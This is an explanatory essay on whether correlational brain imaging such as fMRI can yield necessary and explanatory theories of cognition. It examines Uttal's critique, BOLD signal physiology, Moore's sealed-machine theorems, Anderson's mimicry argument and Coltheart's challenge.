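# Can correlational brain imaging establish necessary and explanatory theories of cognition?

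## What does it mean to say that brain imaging gives only sufficient, descriptive theories?

Functional brain imaging records activity in the brains of living people while they see, move, remember or reason. The best-known method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used it to find out which parts of the brain become active during which mental tasks, and many expect the findings to add up eventually to a theory of how the brain produces thought. In a 2014 article, the American psychologist William Uttal argued instead that imaging yields theories that are at most sufficient and descriptive, and concluded that "a necessary and explanatory neural theory of mental activity is not on the horizon".

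In *Macroneural Theories in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Uttal (2015) treats it as common ground that the mind is a function of the brain. For him, the obstacle to explaining how is the limit on what researchers can find out. He admits that most people in cognitive neuroscience, the field that studies how the brain carries out mental activity, presume that an explanation is possible and that they are getting closer to it.

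The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* traces the search for where mental functions happen in the brain from the phrenology of Franz Joseph Gall, through the nineteenth-century neurologists who matched their patients' speech problems to brain damage found at autopsy, to present-day imaging. Scanners removed some practical obstacles, such as having to wait for an autopsy, but according to the entry, the form of the argument from evidence to location seems to have stayed the same.

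### Four kinds of theory

Suppose a clerk takes a shuffled stack of exam papers into an office, shuts the door, and comes out with the stack in alphabetical order. She might have used insertion, picking up the papers one at a time and sliding each into its place among those already sorted. Or she might have used selection, repeatedly finding the paper whose name comes first among those remaining and adding it to the end of the sorted stack. Both procedures produce the same ordered stack from the same shuffled one.

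A theory is *sufficient* if the mechanism it proposes would, if real, produce the observations, though other mechanisms would too. For someone waiting in the corridor, insertion and selection are both sufficient theories of the clerk. A theory is *necessary* if its mechanism is the only one compatible with the evidence. Uttal's article doesn't define "necessary", so this definition is inferred from his usage, which contrasts necessary theories with models that merely could be true.

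Whether a theory is necessary in this sense depends on how much evidence there is. With *n* papers, selection takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons of names whatever order the papers start in, or 190 for a stack of 20. Insertion also takes 190 if the papers start in reverse order. But if they are already in order, and the clerk checks each new paper against the last one in her ordered pile, she needs only 19. An observer who hands her a sorted stack can therefore rule out selection if she reappears almost at once. Insertion is still not a necessary theory, because she might instead be going through the stack repeatedly, swapping any neighbours that are out of order and stopping after a pass with no swaps, which also takes 19 comparisons on a sorted stack.

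The other pair of terms concerns what a theory contains. A *descriptive* theory summarises or predicts observations without identifying what produces them. The observer in the corridor might notice that the clerk takes about four times as long when there are twice as many papers, and use that rule to predict when the door will open. An *explanatory* theory identifies what produces the observations, and how. The neuroscientist Sander van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates the difference with a speedometer. The pointer predicts a car's speed very accurately, but it does not help make the car go, and someone who predicts from it need not understand the car at all. Van Bree holds that an explanation of cognition must specify a mechanism, meaning a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions produce the phenomenon.

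Whether a theory is necessary or merely sufficient is a separate question from whether it is explanatory or merely descriptive, though the two are easy to confuse. A full account of sorting by insertion is explanatory in form because it lays out every step, but it is only sufficient as long as other procedures fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers of science call this a "how-possibly" explanation and reserve "how-actually" for an account of how the system actually works. The rule about twice as many papers, by contrast, proposes no mechanism, so the question of rival mechanisms does not yet arise. Uttal is therefore making two complaints, that the evidence is compatible with too many theories and that the theories on offer do not explain. A reply to one may not answer the other.

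Neuroscientists also call brain regions and cells "necessary", but in a different sense. Grace Lindsay describes how they test such claims in an essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. To show that a component is necessary for a function, researchers inactivate it and check that the function fails. To show that it is sufficient, they restore or over-activate it and check that the function returns or grows stronger. Lindsay thinks these labels are loose even in this sense. For example, a brainstem structure may count as "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, even though the mouse also needs lungs to cry.

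Showing that a brain region is necessary for a task does not establish a necessary theory of how the task is done. If someone takes away the clerk's desk lamp, she stops sorting, so the lamp is necessary for the task. But we learn nothing about whether she sorts by insertion or by selection.

### What Uttal counted as a theory

Part of the disagreement comes from Uttal's high standard for what counts as a theory. In his 2015 book, he pictures a pyramid with particular findings at the bottom, laws and principles further up, and a theory uniting them at the top. In his view, no amount of data is a theory until someone extracts general principles from it. His example from physics is the measurement, published in 1920, of how the sun's gravity bends light. It had little practical significance by itself, but he calls it "world changing" as a test of Einstein's general relativity.

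Uttal places what he calls a *prototheory* between the data and a complete explanatory theory. Prototheories include organised collections of data, preliminary interpretations, simulations and statements of correlation. They usually explain very little, though they may prompt work that explains more. He concedes that the boundaries of the category are unclear. He allows only that imaging may provide the raw materials of a prototheory if comparable experiments give consistent results.

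Van Bree, who is far more hopeful about the field, makes a similar distinction and calls much of its work "premechanistic". For example, investigators studying language might find four brain regions whose activity correlates with the processing of sounds, words, grammar and meaning. They might then show that each region matters by disrupting it, and use timing to work out the order in which the regions operate. They would then have a map of where and when language processing happens, but no account of how the cells in any of the regions turn inputs into outputs. Van Bree regards such maps as a framework that later research can fill in with mechanisms, whereas Uttal doubted that this would happen.

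### What an fMRI study measures

The scanner detects a magnetic effect of deoxygenated haemoglobin, not the firing of neurons. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and it is deoxygenated once it has given that oxygen up. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, they use more oxygen, which by itself would increase the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin. But the blood vessels respond by supplying extra blood, which delivers more oxygen than the neurons use. The amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin therefore falls, and the signal rises. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

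*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured these quantities separately in 40 people. In the regions where the BOLD signal rose during mental arithmetic, it rose by 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen consumption by 3.1%. Brain maps are therefore based on changes of well under one percent in a by-product of neural activity. According to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the signal corresponds more closely to the input that neurons receive and process locally than to the spikes they send to distant cells.

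More alarmingly, Epp and colleagues also reported that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the one the signal would suggest. But estimates of oxygen consumption vary widely from person to person, and a later reanalysis of the same data found no statistically reliable direction of change in 77.2% of the voxels it examined. Where the direction was clear, rises in the signal almost always went with rises in oxygen consumption. Falls in the signal are much harder to interpret, according to both analyses.

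A *voxel* is the smallest volume of brain for which the scan gives a separate value. It is typically a few millimetres on a side, and a three-millimetre cube of cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The standard analysis, which *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* sets out, tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal rises and falls in step with a reference pattern that the experimenter derives from the timing of the task. The coloured patches on a published brain image mark the voxels that pass this statistical test. The philosopher Colin Klein has argued, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that such images are poor evidence about what a region does and are better read as marking places that deserve further study.

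Nearly all of this depends on comparison, because a living brain is always active and the signal in a single condition means little. In the calculation task used by Epp and colleagues, for example, participants saw a row of three numbers and chose the number that should come next. In the control task, they saw a row of letters and pressed a button to show whether the first was a vowel. Both tasks involve looking at symbols and pressing buttons, but only the first involves arithmetic. Subtracting the control signal from the calculation signal should therefore leave the signal due to arithmetic.

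The name for this is *cognitive subtraction*, and it rests on an assumption that psychologists call *pure insertion*. As *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* puts it, the assumption is that separable mental processes exist and that, to a first approximation, the activity of one does not influence another. In other words, an experimenter can add a mental step and leave the rest as they were. Write *a* for the signal due to looking, *b* for the signal due to pressing the button and *c* for the signal due to calculating. If looking and pressing go on exactly as before, then

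(*a* + *b* + *c*) − (*a* + *b*) = *c*.

But people may well look at a row of numbers differently when they have to work something out from it. They may stare harder, or go back over the row. If the looking and pressing terms become *a′* and *b′* during calculation, the subtraction gives

(*a′* + *b′* + *c*) − (*a* + *b*) = *c* + (*a′* − *a*) + (*b′* − *b*),

and nothing in the result shows how much of it is arithmetic. (The tidy sum is an assumption too, since the processes might combine in some way other than addition.) Later studies replaced bare subtraction with statistical models that give a proper measure of uncertainty. Critics have faulted those models in turn for assuming that the brain supports cognitive processes in a linear way.

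This kind of evidence is *correlational* because the experimenter changes the task and measures how brain activity varies with it, but does not change that activity directly.

### Uttal's case in five premises

Uttal made his arguments over many years and several books, and the 2014 article draws on most of them. They can be arranged as five premises.

1. Observation leaves many mechanisms open. Different internal arrangements can produce the same outward behaviour, as the clerk's procedures do, and Uttal held that no amount of watching from outside will reduce the candidates to one. For support he looked to the mathematical study of sealed machines, and in particular to a theorem that Edward Moore published in 1956.

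2. Pooling destroys the information that matters. Uttal uses "macroneural" for any measure that sums the activity of a great many neurons, and "microneuronal" for measures that preserve the identity of each cell. He expected that the foundation of cognition, if anyone finds it, will turn out to be the interaction of individual neurons in networks. An fMRI signal adds those neurons together. A toy case gives an idea of the loss. Twenty neurons, each either firing or silent, can form 1,048,576 different patterns, but the number of them firing can take only 21 values. A total of ten is compatible with 184,756 patterns. If a thought depends on which neurons are firing, the total will not reveal the thought, and a voxel contains vastly more than twenty neurons.

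3. Mental terms are ill defined. Cognitive neuroscience has one foot in the measurable chemistry and electricity of nerve cells. The other, Uttal complains, is in notions such as thought, consciousness, attention and emotion, which nobody has pinned down to anything like the same degree. "Attention" can mean staying alert through a dull lecture, or following one voice in a noisy room. An experimenter who sets out to find where attention happens needs to know what would count as finding it, and Uttal thought that psychology had not supplied the answer.

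4. Success with the senses does not carry over to thought. Physiologists have found neurons in the visual system that respond to edges, to colours and to particular directions of motion. Uttal did not dispute that kind of result. In sensory research, though, the experimenter controls a physical stimulus and can measure it, and so can check the neural response against something outside the head. A decision or a train of reasoning offers no such yardstick. In his view, then, progress on vision or touch was no evidence that a theory of thinking would follow by the same route.

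5. Complexity blocks a neuron-by-neuron account. If pooled signals are too coarse, the obvious remedy is to record the cells individually. The human brain has some 86 billion of them, each with a great many connections, and Uttal argued that the number of possible interactions may defeat any attempt at computation or data handling "for the foreseeable future". The question remains live: *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* takes up the same general worry.

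In the 2015 book, Uttal also questions the data themselves. He suggests that some reported links between brain regions and mental functions may be statistical artefacts of small samples and lenient thresholds. He points to two studies from 2012, one by Thyreau and colleagues and one by Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues. If their findings are replicated, he says, there would be no robust evidence for the separate, localisable regions assumed in many imaging studies.

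The pooling and complexity arguments are meant to work together. Whole-brain scans face the pooling problem, and studying single cells instead leads to the complexity problem. Neither is a purely logical barrier, since a new instrument might overcome the first and enough computing power the second, and Uttal's phrase "not on the horizon" leaves room for that. The premise about observation, if it is right, would hold even for a perfect scanner. But it doesn't show that theories can't be explanatory, because a theory could describe a mechanism in full detail and still have rivals that fit the evidence just as well. The complaint about mental terms applies earlier, when a researcher decides what the theory is supposed to be about.

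Uttal recommended that psychologists revive behaviourism rather than wait for better imaging machines. They would measure what people do under known conditions and look for laws in those measurements, without trying to divide the mind into parts and locate each one in the brain.

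## Can observation from outside single out one mechanism?

Uttal's premise about observation from outside relies on *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), in which the American mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about the inside of a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits more than one theory. Moore's machines are simple enough that one can prove how far this problem extends, and it is less severe than Uttal supposed.

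### Moore's sealed machines

A Moore machine has a finite number of internal states. Each state produces one output, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input. An example is a box with one button and one lamp. The experimenter can press the button and look at the lamp, but can't open the box.

Machine A has two states, one with its lamp off and one with it on, and each press switches it between them. Machine B has four states in a ring, and each press moves it to the next. B's lamp is off in its first state, on in its second, and off in its third and fourth. Both machines begin in their first state.

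| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Machine B | off | on | off | off | off | on |

Someone who stops after two presses has seen the same thing from both boxes, though a third press would have told them apart. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. This holds even if the experimenter has several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state, and can try a different series of inputs on each. One such alternative is the original machine with an added counter that keeps track of the number of inputs. It copies the original until the count passes the length of the longest run in the experiment, and after that it can do anything.

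Uttal quotes Moore's theorem as if it concerned machines that are "experimentally indistinguishable" from the original, but Moore wrote "distinguishable". In Moore's theorem, some further experiment would rule out each rival machine. The experimenter can keep eliminating rivals, though she will never finish because there will always be more. On Uttal's wording, no experiment could ever eliminate the rivals, so there would be little point in continuing.

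Rivals of that second sort exist. Machine C is the same as machine B except that its lamp is on in the fourth state, so it runs off, on, off, on and then repeats. From outside, C always behaves like A, although C has four internal states and A has two. Uttal has therefore treated two separate problems as one. Finite data leave future behaviour open, which is the problem with A and B, but an experimenter who knew all future behaviour still could not tell whether the internal structure was A's or C's.

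Moore also showed what an experimenter can learn if she already knows something about the machine. Suppose she knows that the box has at most two states. Then the readings off, on, off determine all its later behaviour, because one state must be dark and the other lit, and she has seen each lead to the other. If the limit is four states, she needs four presses, which give five readings. At least one state must then have occurred twice, and from there the machine can only repeat itself. The same reasoning works for any number of states, so if the lamp has alternated through a thousand presses, any machine that will eventually stop alternating must have more than a thousand states.

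For machines with more buttons, Moore proved that a single finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows how many states, inputs and outputs it has, and if the machine meets two conditions. Every state must be reachable from every other, because otherwise one press might permanently shut the experimenter out of part of the machine. And no two states may be duplicates, which excludes machines such as C. The mechanism is then *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence could single it out from all its rivals, at least at the level of which state leads to which, since a relay and a rolling ball could both implement machine A.

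That is of little practical help. With ten states, two buttons and a lamp that is either on or off, there are 10²⁰ ways to write the rule for moving between states and 2¹⁰ ways to assign the lamp, or about 10²³ descriptions. Many of these describe the same machine with its states numbered differently, but about 10¹⁶ would remain without the duplicates. A brain presumably has a finite number of distinguishable states too, but if each of its 86 billion neurons could only be on or off, that number would be 2 to the power of 86 billion, too large a limit for any experiment to exploit. Psychologists also lack Moore's supply of identical copies. They can test many people, or one person many times, but people differ from one another, and doing a task once changes a person slightly.

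Moore's bounded result shows that a scientist who dismisses the counting machine as contrived is in effect assuming that the real mechanism is small enough. Each further press makes that assumption safer. No number of presses makes the favoured theory necessary, but Uttal complained that the candidates would stay numerous, and in this setting many of them are ruled out.

### Two theories that always give the same answer

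The psychologist John Anderson applied a similar argument to theories of the mind in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). Psychologists were arguing over whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as abstract propositions, which are statements that can be true or false and are not tied to any particular wording. Anderson held that behaviour alone could not settle this, because nobody can evaluate a claim about how the mind represents something without also saying what processes operate on the representation. A different representation will yield the same behaviour if the processes are changed to suit it.

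Suppose a psychologist asks someone to imagine the letter N turned a quarter-turn clockwise and to say what letter it has become. On a pictorial theory, the person has a grid of dots in the shape of an N and rotates the grid, which then shows a Z. On a propositional theory, she has a list of strokes: an upright on the left, an upright on the right, and a diagonal from top left to bottom right. She then applies rules that rewrite the left upright as a horizontal at the top, the right upright as a horizontal at the bottom, and the diagonal as one from top right to bottom left. The new list describes a Z, so she answers "Z" on either theory.

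The trick generalises. Let *E* be the step that encodes what the person sees, *P* the process that transforms the representation, and *D* the step that turns the result into a response. Now choose any translation *f* that converts representations of the first kind into representations of the second kind, and that also works in reverse (write *f*⁻¹ for the reverse translation). The rival theory encodes and then translates, so *E\** is *E* followed by *f*. Its process *P\** is *f*⁻¹, then *P*, then *f*. Its response step *D\** is *f*⁻¹ followed by *D*. Every translation meets its own reversal and cancels, so for any stimulus *x*

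*D\**(*P\**(*E\**(*x*))) = *D*(*P*(*E*(*x*))).

The rival theory therefore mimics the original exactly, in the way that machine C mimics machine A.

Anderson used the freedom to choose processes to defend a theory he didn't hold. He had been on the propositional side, where critics objected that images behave as if the mind had already interpreted them. For example, people can call up "my living room" at once, without searching through a mental stack of unlabelled pictures. He replied with a deliberately "brazen" picture model, which stores pictures as arrays of coloured dots, stores strings of words separately, and links the two. The word strings serve as an index, so the phrase "my living room" leads straight to the right array. In his illustration, the model stores a chess position as several overlapping, labelled pictures, with some squares missing and one king in the wrong place. He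 thought parts of the model outrageous, and offered it only to show that the standard objections could not refute it.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. Hayes-Roth challenged the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of competing theories. This is a serious gap because "The cup is to the left of the plate" fits many pictures, with the cup at different distances, and nobody can recover the original picture from the sentence. A theory that stores only the sentence can't mimic a pictorial theory if someone asks how far apart the two objects were. A propositional theorist who then adds the distance has changed her theory after seeing the data. Hayes-Roth also rejected the idea that propositional models deserve equal credibility just because they can account for findings gathered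 in support of images.

Zenon Pylyshyn, the cognitive scientist from whom Anderson had taken the idea of judging representation and process as a pair, also replied to him in 1979. He argued that matching a person's answers is too weak a test of a computational model. The model should also go through the same steps, and the relative times people take on different problems are evidence about those steps. The observer in the corridor likewise used timing to rule out selection as the clerk's method.

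Timing doesn't defeat mimicry altogether, because the rival theorist can adjust the times as well. If people take longer over larger rotations, she can say that the rewriting rules turn the letter only a few degrees at each step. But she would have had no reason to say so if the pictorial theory hadn't already predicted the longer times. Anderson established that the label "pictorial" or "propositional" has no testable content by itself. But if different people work out two theories in full, for independent reasons, the theories may well differ in predictions that a psychologist can test. Anderson also allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the field, for instance by showing whether people use one code for words and images or two. He was pessimistic about settling the character of the representation itself, "barring decisive physiological data".

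### Adding lamps to the box

Anderson's argument does not cover brain imaging, because imaging supplies physiological data. Moore's might, because the scanner may be better described as adding outputs to the box than as letting the experimenter look inside it. Engineers have deliberately added outputs to electronic circuits that are hard to test because their existing outputs don't reveal what state they are in. *Design of Diagnosable Sequential Machines Utilizing Extra Outputs* (Fujiwara and Kinoshita, 1974) gave an algorithm for adding the smallest number of outputs that lets a tester work out a machine's starting state from its outputs alone.

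Suppose an engineer fits machine C with a second lamp that lights only in the third and fourth states. The box now has four different displays. Machine A has only two states, so it can never have more than two displays, however many lamps it has. An observer can now easily tell the two machines apart, which no experiment could do before. Observing brain activity could in principle distinguish two psychological theories in the same way, if they predict identical behaviour but different brain activity.

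That proviso is demanding, because neither the pictorial nor the propositional account of the rotated N mentions neurons. A theorist who wants imaging to decide between them must first say what a grid of dots or a list of strokes would look like in the brain. Extra outputs also don't close the gap that Moore's theorem describes, since a machine with a hundred lamps can still respond unexpectedly to the next press. But they mean that premise one, by itself, is a poor argument against imaging. Uttal also needs his second premise, that the particular outputs a scanner provides reveal too little.

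### What a sum leaves out

Four neurons might fire 10, 0, 10 and 0 times during a short interval in one condition, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 times in another. The total is 20 in both cases, so a measure that records only the total can't distinguish a condition in which only two cells fire from one in which all four fire equally.

A real voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, over time as well as space. A neuron can fire many times in one second, but the scanner in the main experiment by Epp and colleagues recorded a new value every 1.2 seconds, and the blood supply takes several seconds to respond to a burst of activity. If two neurons fire one after the other, the scan will usually look the same whichever fired first.

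This loss is certain, but Uttal concedes that it matters only if the brain encodes thought in the activity of individual neurons. Physicists can work out the pressure of the air in a room without knowing how each molecule is moving, and their excellent theory of gases deals almost entirely in pooled quantities. With words, however, pooling loses something essential, since counting how often each letter appears gives the same result for "listen" and "silent". Uttal believed that cognition is like words in this respect. He had reasons, since neighbouring cells often respond to different things, but his belief is a hypothesis about the brain, and showing that sums lose information can't establish it.

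Even if Uttal was right about the encoding, a sum can still rule out a theory. If a theory predicts that the four cells will fire 40 times in total and the measured total is 20, the theory is wrong, whichever cells fired. Smaller voxels can also distinguish some patterns that have the same total. If the four cells are split into two pairs and each pair is measured separately, the pattern 10, 10, 0, 0 gives readings of 20 and 0, while 5, 5, 5, 5 gives 10 and 10. But the original pattern 10, 0, 10, 0 also gives 10 and 10, so it still can't be distinguished from 5, 5, 5, 5. How much a scan loses therefore depends on how the brain arranges its cells. Voxel totals preserve a good deal of the pattern if cells with similar roles sit together, but very little if they are thoroughly mixed.

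### When the signal falls and oxygen use rises

The toy cases flatter fMRI, because they assume that the scanner reports the sum correctly. What it actually reports depends on the balance between the blood supply and the use of oxygen, and that balance can tip either way. The work of Epp and colleagues shows how, with the help of an established equation known as the Davis model. Let *f* now stand for blood flow during a task divided by blood flow beforehand, and *r* for oxygen consumption during the task divided by consumption beforehand. Then

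signal change = *M*[1 − *f*^(α − β) × *r*^β].

*M* is the largest possible signal change, and α and β are constants related to blood vessels. Suppose these have typical values (*M* = 5.5%, α = 0.23, β = 1.3) and a patch of brain raises its oxygen consumption by 23%. If blood flow rises twice as much, by 46%, the signal rises by about 0.7%. If blood flow rises by only 5%, the signal falls by 1.3%. The tissue does the same extra work in both cases, but a brain map would show an activation in the first and a deactivation in the second.

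A patch of brain can manage on so little extra blood because it normally takes only some of the oxygen from the blood it gets, so it can meet a higher demand by extracting a larger fraction. Epp and colleagues found that the voxels whose signal changed in the opposite direction to their oxygen consumption met changes in demand mainly by adjusting this fraction. These voxels also extracted a smaller fraction during the undemanding control task, which left them with more oxygen in reserve. The other voxels relied mainly on changes in blood flow.

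Their most telling comparison holds the location fixed. Besides the arithmetic task, some of the participants did a memory task in which they recalled events from their own lives. Certain voxels gave a higher signal than in the control task when people were remembering, and a lower one when they were calculating. During remembering, the signal in these voxels rose by 0.32%, blood flow by 5.9% and oxygen consumption by 3.5%, much as the textbook account would predict. During calculation the signal fell by 0.29%, and blood flow fell slightly, by 0.5%. But oxygen consumption rose by 1.7%. Someone with only the usual fMRI maps would conclude that these places worked less hard during arithmetic than during the control task, when on the oxygen figures they worked harder. (The maps would still be right that remembering took more out of them than arithmetic did.)

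In the comparison of arithmetic with the control task, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction to the signal in 31% of voxels with a rising signal and 66% of those with a falling one. For the memory task, the figures were 12% and 54%. The team repeated the arithmetic comparison on ten new people, with the voxel sizes of the different scans matched, and found 40% for both kinds of voxel.

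These percentages are uncertain. Measurements of oxygen consumption in a single voxel are very noisy, so for the voxel-by-voxel analysis the team calculated it partly from the BOLD signal. They also measured the change in blood volume during arithmetic in only ten of the 40 participants and estimated it for the rest. The reanalysis that found no reliable direction of change in most voxels suggests that many of the supposed contradictions may be noise around zero. Epp and colleagues also ran checks that concentrated on voxels with significant changes in blood flow or oxygen consumption and left out those where large vessels might distort the result. In these checks, 11% to 29% of the rises and 68% to 78% of the falls were still contradictory.

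Falling signals are hard to interpret in other experiments too. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes their origins as unclear. Electrical recordings provide substantial evidence that they accompany inhibitory activity, in which some neurons make others less likely to fire, and in some cases a reduction in firing. Other researchers have suggested that a signal can also fall because neurons become much *more* active, as in a seizure, and use oxygen faster than the blood delivers it. A blue patch on a brain map, which marks a falling signal, is therefore compatible with opposite accounts of what the cells are doing, and how their activity relates to thought is a further question. A red patch, which marks a rising signal, is much better evidence of increased activity, though not certain.

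### Which of these limits belong to imaging

Moore's theorem about finite experiments applies to every science. Physicists have made a finite number of measurements of gravity, and someone could always write down a law that agrees with all of them but fails on a later one. Physicists don't doubt general relativity for this reason, and general relativity is Uttal's own example of what a theory should be. If the theorem showed that cognitive neuroscience can't have a necessary theory, it would show the same about physics, and Uttal would be holding imaging to a standard that no empirical science meets.

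The problem of machines A and C also extends well beyond imaging. It is worst for researchers who record only inputs and outputs, as Uttal's behaviourists would. A psychologist who still wants to know the mechanism has good reason to record more outputs from the box, and imaging provides some. But even complete access does not remove the problem, as trained neural networks that solve the same task in different ways will illustrate.

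Pooling occurs in any science that measures aggregates, from the study of gases to economics, and how serious a problem it is depends on the field. In brain research, it also affects methods that don't measure blood flow, such as scalp recordings of electrical activity.

The ambiguity of the blood signal is specific to fMRI and related methods, and researchers can reduce it with better measurements. Epp and colleagues did so by measuring blood flow and oxygen extraction alongside the usual signal. This required an injection of contrast agent and about six minutes of scanning for each measurement of blood flow, whereas the ordinary fMRI scan could switch between tasks every 30 seconds.

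## Can imaging data decide between rival theories of cognition?

Brain imaging data can help decide between two theories of cognition only if we know what each theory predicts the data will show. In 2006, in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, the psychologist Max Coltheart claimed that no imaging study had yet produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories, and he challenged neuroscientists to prove him wrong.

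### Coltheart's challenge

Coltheart's terms sound easy to meet. They require two theories of some mental ability, both stated in purely psychological language. One must predict a certain pattern of imaging data, the other must predict its absence, and a study must then show which prediction is right. A result would count if it made one theory more credible than the other, even if it wasn't conclusive. Coltheart claimed only that no study had met these terms so far, so a later study could overturn his claim.

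Coltheart had gone much further in 2004, when he set out an "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological" position in a passage that the philosopher Adina Roskies (2009) quotes in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*. On this view, facts about the brain place no limits on what kind of information-processing system the mind could be, just as knowing a computer's hardware tells us nothing serious about its software. If that is right, no imaging result could ever count for or against a theory of cognition.

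Mike Page argues in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that imaging might contribute so little because theories of cognition usually make no necessary predictions about where in the brain anything happens, so data about location can't be used to decide between them. One of his examples is a dispute over how people read a numeral such as "7" aloud. Some psychologists think that a reader has to retrieve the number's meaning before saying the word, and others think that she can skip this step. A region called the intraparietal sulcus seems to be involved in representing what numbers mean, so one might scan people while they read digits and look for activity there. But a reader could think of the meaning without needing it to say the word, so activity in that region, however strong, wouldn't count against the view that she can skip it.

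Roskies accepts part of this diagnosis and uses it against Coltheart. If a theory may mention only stimuli, responses and mental functions, it can't by itself predict a pattern of brain activity, so nobody could meet the challenge on the terms he set. Her example is one of the replies he rejected, in which the neuropsychologist Carlo Umiltà contrasted two theories of attention. They disagree about whether a single cognitive system or two separate ones govern the attention that people direct deliberately and the attention that something in the environment captures. Umiltà thought imaging supported separate systems because it had shown different brain networks at work. Coltheart answered that these were really theories about the brain, since nothing in Umiltà's paper would change if one replaced "cognitive system" with "brain system". Roskies compares this to arguing that a statement about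 whales is really about octopuses because swapping the words would have made it about octopuses.

Roskies's solution is to let the challenger add an explicit assumption, called a *linking proposition*, that connects the psychological theory to the brain. She proposes a modest one, that activity in the same structures is evidence of the same functions and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. With this addition, Umiltà's data do favour separate systems. Coltheart had little room to object, because he had said that he accepted some systematic mapping from psychological functions to brain structures. Roskies thinks there is good reason to accept such a mapping, since damage to a small part of the brain often disrupts one ability and leaves others intact.

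The psychologist Richard Henson, whose studies Coltheart had criticised, objected instead to the standard of proof. In his reply, Henson (2006) argued that a single dataset hardly ever settles a dispute in psychology, and that Coltheart's own examples of decisive behavioural evidence could also be disputed. Coltheart had cited four patients who had partly lost their knowledge of what words mean, yet could still read irregularly spelled words aloud. He concluded that reading such words doesn't require access to their meanings. Henson pointed to a study of 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys such knowledge. Those who had lost more of it read irregular words worse. Three patients had at first read normally, like the four Coltheart cited, but their reading deteriorated as the disease progressed.

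Both replies count against the sweeping claim of 2004. Page's complaint still holds in a narrower form, because everything now depends on the linking proposition, and Roskies's version is weak. Under that version, separate systems are somewhat more probable when the scans differ, but no one knows by how much.

### Results that could not have gone the other way

In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart asked when imaging can inform theories, a much softer position than the one he had described in 2004. He separated studies that try to locate a mental process from studies that try to test a theory. Studies that try to locate a process have to take their definition of it from psychology, so they rely on cognitive theories without testing them. In *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition*, Tressoldi (2012) had surveyed articles from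 2007 to 2011 to estimate how much of the field was trying to test theories. *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition* also draws this distinction, and describes many fMRI studies as designed to investigate what brain regions do rather than to test a theory.

Even a study designed to test a theory can commit what Coltheart called the *consistency fallacy*, which is to offer a result as support for a theory merely because the two are consistent, without showing that some other possible result would have been inconsistent with the theory. Suppose a psychologist believes that people hold words and visual patterns in separate short-term stores. She scans volunteers as they remember one or the other, finds different regions active, and concludes that this supports her theory. But her theory would also have been consistent with the same regions being active for both, because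 two stores can occupy one region, and even a single voxel can contain many neurons of both sorts. On Coltheart's view, her result therefore doesn't support the theory. He raised this objection to work by John Jonides and colleagues.

Researchers have also used imaging to test two theories of reasoning. Mental logic theory holds that people reason by applying rules to sentence-like representations. Mental model theory holds that they build something like a spatial model of the situation and look for counterexamples. Several teams took left-hemisphere activity as a sign of mental logic and right-hemisphere activity as a sign of mental models. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviewed their results, which were mixed, and doubted that any proponent of either theory would have given it up because of them. One team suggested that left-hemisphere activity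 might also fit mental model theory, since people have to understand the wording of an argument before they can model it.

But the rule against citing merely consistent evidence is too strict. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, point out that a result can properly raise confidence in a theory even when no outcome would have refuted it. Suppose two theories of memory start out equally probable. The first makes activity in the frontal cortex somewhat likely, with a probability of 0.6, while the second says nothing about the brain, so that activity there is a coin toss. If the activity appears, Bayes's theorem gives the first theory a probability of

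0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

If the predicted result doesn't appear, the theory's probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44. If the result does appear, the theory gains a little because it took a small risk. Coltheart's point still holds in part. A theory gains nothing from any outcome if its rival makes every outcome just as likely, and a gain of five percentage points is small for an expensive scan.

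### Forward inference

In *forward inference*, a researcher chooses between cognitive theories by whether two conditions produce different brain activity. (Reverse inference goes from activity in a region to the mental process that a person is engaged in.) In Henson's method (*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, 2006), the researcher must find, before scanning anyone, two conditions that differ in at least one mental process according to one theory, but only in the amount of a single process according to the other. Qualitatively different patterns of activity in the two conditions are evidence for the first theory.

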